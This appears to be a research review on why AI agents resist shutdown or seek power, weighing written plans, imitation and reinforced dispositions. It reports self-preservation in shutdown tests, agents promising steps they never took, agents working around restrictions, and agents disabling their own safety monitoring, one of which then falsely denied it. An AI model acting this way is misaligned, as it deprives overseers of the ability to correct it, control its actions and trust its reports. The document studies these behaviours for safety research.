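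The first two rows suggest that agents sometimes act to protect themselves, since the decision is otherwise the same. But the last row suggests that an agent that protects itself may just be reluctant to cut anything. The difference in that row wasn't statistically significant, so it doesn't show that agents prefer tools to themselves.

Zhang and colleagues saved the written reasoning of three models. A separate judge found self-preservation in 59–73% of episodes, depending on the model, when the reasoning mentioned the model's own survival and didn't dismiss it as a reason, but in only 14–20% when the reasoning did dismiss it. Models that acted on their written plans would be expected to show this pattern, but it is a correlation, and an underlying tendency could produce both the writing and the behaviour.

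The written reasoning also didn't always match the behaviour. In 19 of the 79 episodes in which gpt-oss-120b showed self-preservation, the model had decided in its reasoning to comply. For Kimi K3 the figure was 43 of 67, though this is less surprising because Kimi usually objected openly and then let the change go ahead. Across all the models, in 35% of the episodes with self-preservation, the agent promised to take the required step but never did. Some of these agents may have meant to deceive, and others may have lost track of what they were doing.

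### Incidents outside shutdown tests

Companies have reported related behaviour that they hadn't set out to provoke. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes such actions by its Claude models on real websites. In most cases the agent had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

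In the same month, OpenAI disclosed two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, according to the ABC News report *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said that this could be "benign" over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation.

Over-persistence is a plausible result of training that rewards finished work, since an agent that gives up at every obstacle receives less reward. It would count as power-seeking on the behavioural definition if it left the agent with more freedom to act than people had allowed it. But a single incident, under one set of conditions, is weak evidence about its cause unless someone reruns it with the reasoning removed or the obstacle changed.

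### Power for its own sake

Reinforcement might do more than make an agent persistent. In *Intrinsic Power Seeking* (2024), Turner, who posts as turntrout, argued that training could lead AI agents to value power in itself. The argument runs as follows:

1. People will set up AI systems to complete tasks reliably and on their own.
2. Doing so reinforces behaviour that completes tasks, and makes it more general.
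3. Many tasks involve gaining power, such as money or access.
4. The AI will therefore gain power in order to complete them, and training will reinforce this again and again.
5. There is a decent chance that the reinforced parts of the network favour gaining power for the AI's own sake, not just for the user's benefit.

The conclusion is that there is a decent chance the AI will seek power for itself when it can, even without a long-term goal or a scheme for taking over. Turner predicts that agents will be easier to steer towards power than towards other goals, and that in unfamiliar situations they will seek power in ways that don't seem to be part of any larger plan.

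The commenter gwern replied that this is ordinary instrumental convergence. An agent that buys spare computing power without being able to say what it is for is being prudent, like a person who buys insurance. Gwern added that every agent has to contain parts that act without considering why. A muscle has no purpose of its own when it contracts because a nerve signals it to, but the movement is still a means to an end. Turner's answer, as another reader paraphrased it, was that the reinforced parts are "just seeking power, just 'cuz", and aren't carrying out a broader plan that calls for power.

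The two descriptions imply different behaviour once gaining power is no longer worthwhile. Suppose an agent can reserve a backup machine at a cost of 1, and a failure without a backup costs 20. If failures happen 10% of the time, the backup saves 0.1 × 20 = 2 on average, so both kinds of agent should reserve it. If engineers then cut the failure rate to 1%, the backup saves only 0.2 on average. A prudent agent that knows about the change will stop reserving the backup, while one that values the backup for its own sake will continue. Another commenter similarly suggested that an agent might seek too much power because seeking it has so often worked.

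The weakest step is the inference from reinforced behaviour to a general preference for power. Training that rewards an agent for requesting file access may strengthen only requests for file access. In *Instrumental Choices*, agents used the permitted but useless shortcut in only one of 210 runs, so there was little sign that they preferred power when it had no use. But the tasks were short, and we don't know how often training had rewarded those models for anything similar. Turner's argument is about agents that spend much of their training on tasks where power helps them get reward.

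### Telling the explanations apart

A language model that avoids shutdown might be following a plan it made in its written reasoning, imitating human writing, or acting on a disposition that training reinforced.

*How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* (2025) favours imitation as the explanation for self-preservation language. It reports that extended prompts made this language stronger in 10 of 12 models, while prompts that limited how a model could describe itself suppressed it in most of them. It interprets this as models recombining what people have written about survival, which often includes pleading and expressions of fear. This would also naturally explain the Base models' results. However, a model with a reinforced disposition might also change its language in response to such prompts, so the result doesn't rule out such a disposition.

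Imitating text can teach a model to defend itself, even in conversations unlike its training examples and with no reward for surviving. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes models trained on single written answers in which an AI defends its continued operation, for example by pointing out that shutdown would lose unfinished work. In a separate test of 36 interactive scenarios, an auditor talked with each model for up to eight turns. The models argued for their own preservation there too, most strongly after training on answers rewritten to include such arguments. The judge described one conversation as clear advocacy without refusal or deception.

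No single observation separates the three explanations, but each predicts a different pattern:

| Change | Plan made in text | Imitation of human writing | Reinforced disposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the written reasoning | Behaviour largely disappears | Behaviour may remain | Behaviour remains |
| Remove talk of death and survival, but keep the incentives | Little change | Behaviour weakens | Little change if training used plain wording |
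| Make staying on useless for the task | Behaviour stops | Depends on how people write about such scenes | May continue if training never included this case |
| Reward power in later training | Little change if the model already sees its use | Little change | Behaviour strengthens |

The existing studies cover parts of this table with different models and tasks. The upgrade scenarios are evidence against a written plan as the source of that bias, and the office tasks are evidence against pure imitation, because usefulness affected behaviour there and dramatic wording didn't. A single study would need to test how all four changes affect the same behaviour. Researchers could train two copies of one model on similar tasks, with extra access increasing the reward for only one copy. They would then test both copies and the original model with reasoning on and off, in plain and dramatic wording,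 and in situations where extra access is or isn't useful.

If the copy rewarded for access gathered more access than the other two models without written reasoning, and kept doing so when the access was useless, that would be strong evidence that training had reinforced a disposition to gather it. If all three models behaved alike and responded mainly to the wording, imitation would be a more likely explanation.

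Removing the reasoning can make a model worse at everything, so an agent might stop resisting shutdown only because it could no longer operate its tools. Researchers could avoid this by leaving most of the reasoning in place and editing only the part about shutdown, much as Bush and colleagues planted routes in the Sokoban agent. For example, they could replace a sentence predicting that shutdown will end the task with one saying that another agent will finish it. If the model then accepts shutdown, its earlier resistance depended on the written prediction. If it still resists, they would have to look for the cause inside the network.
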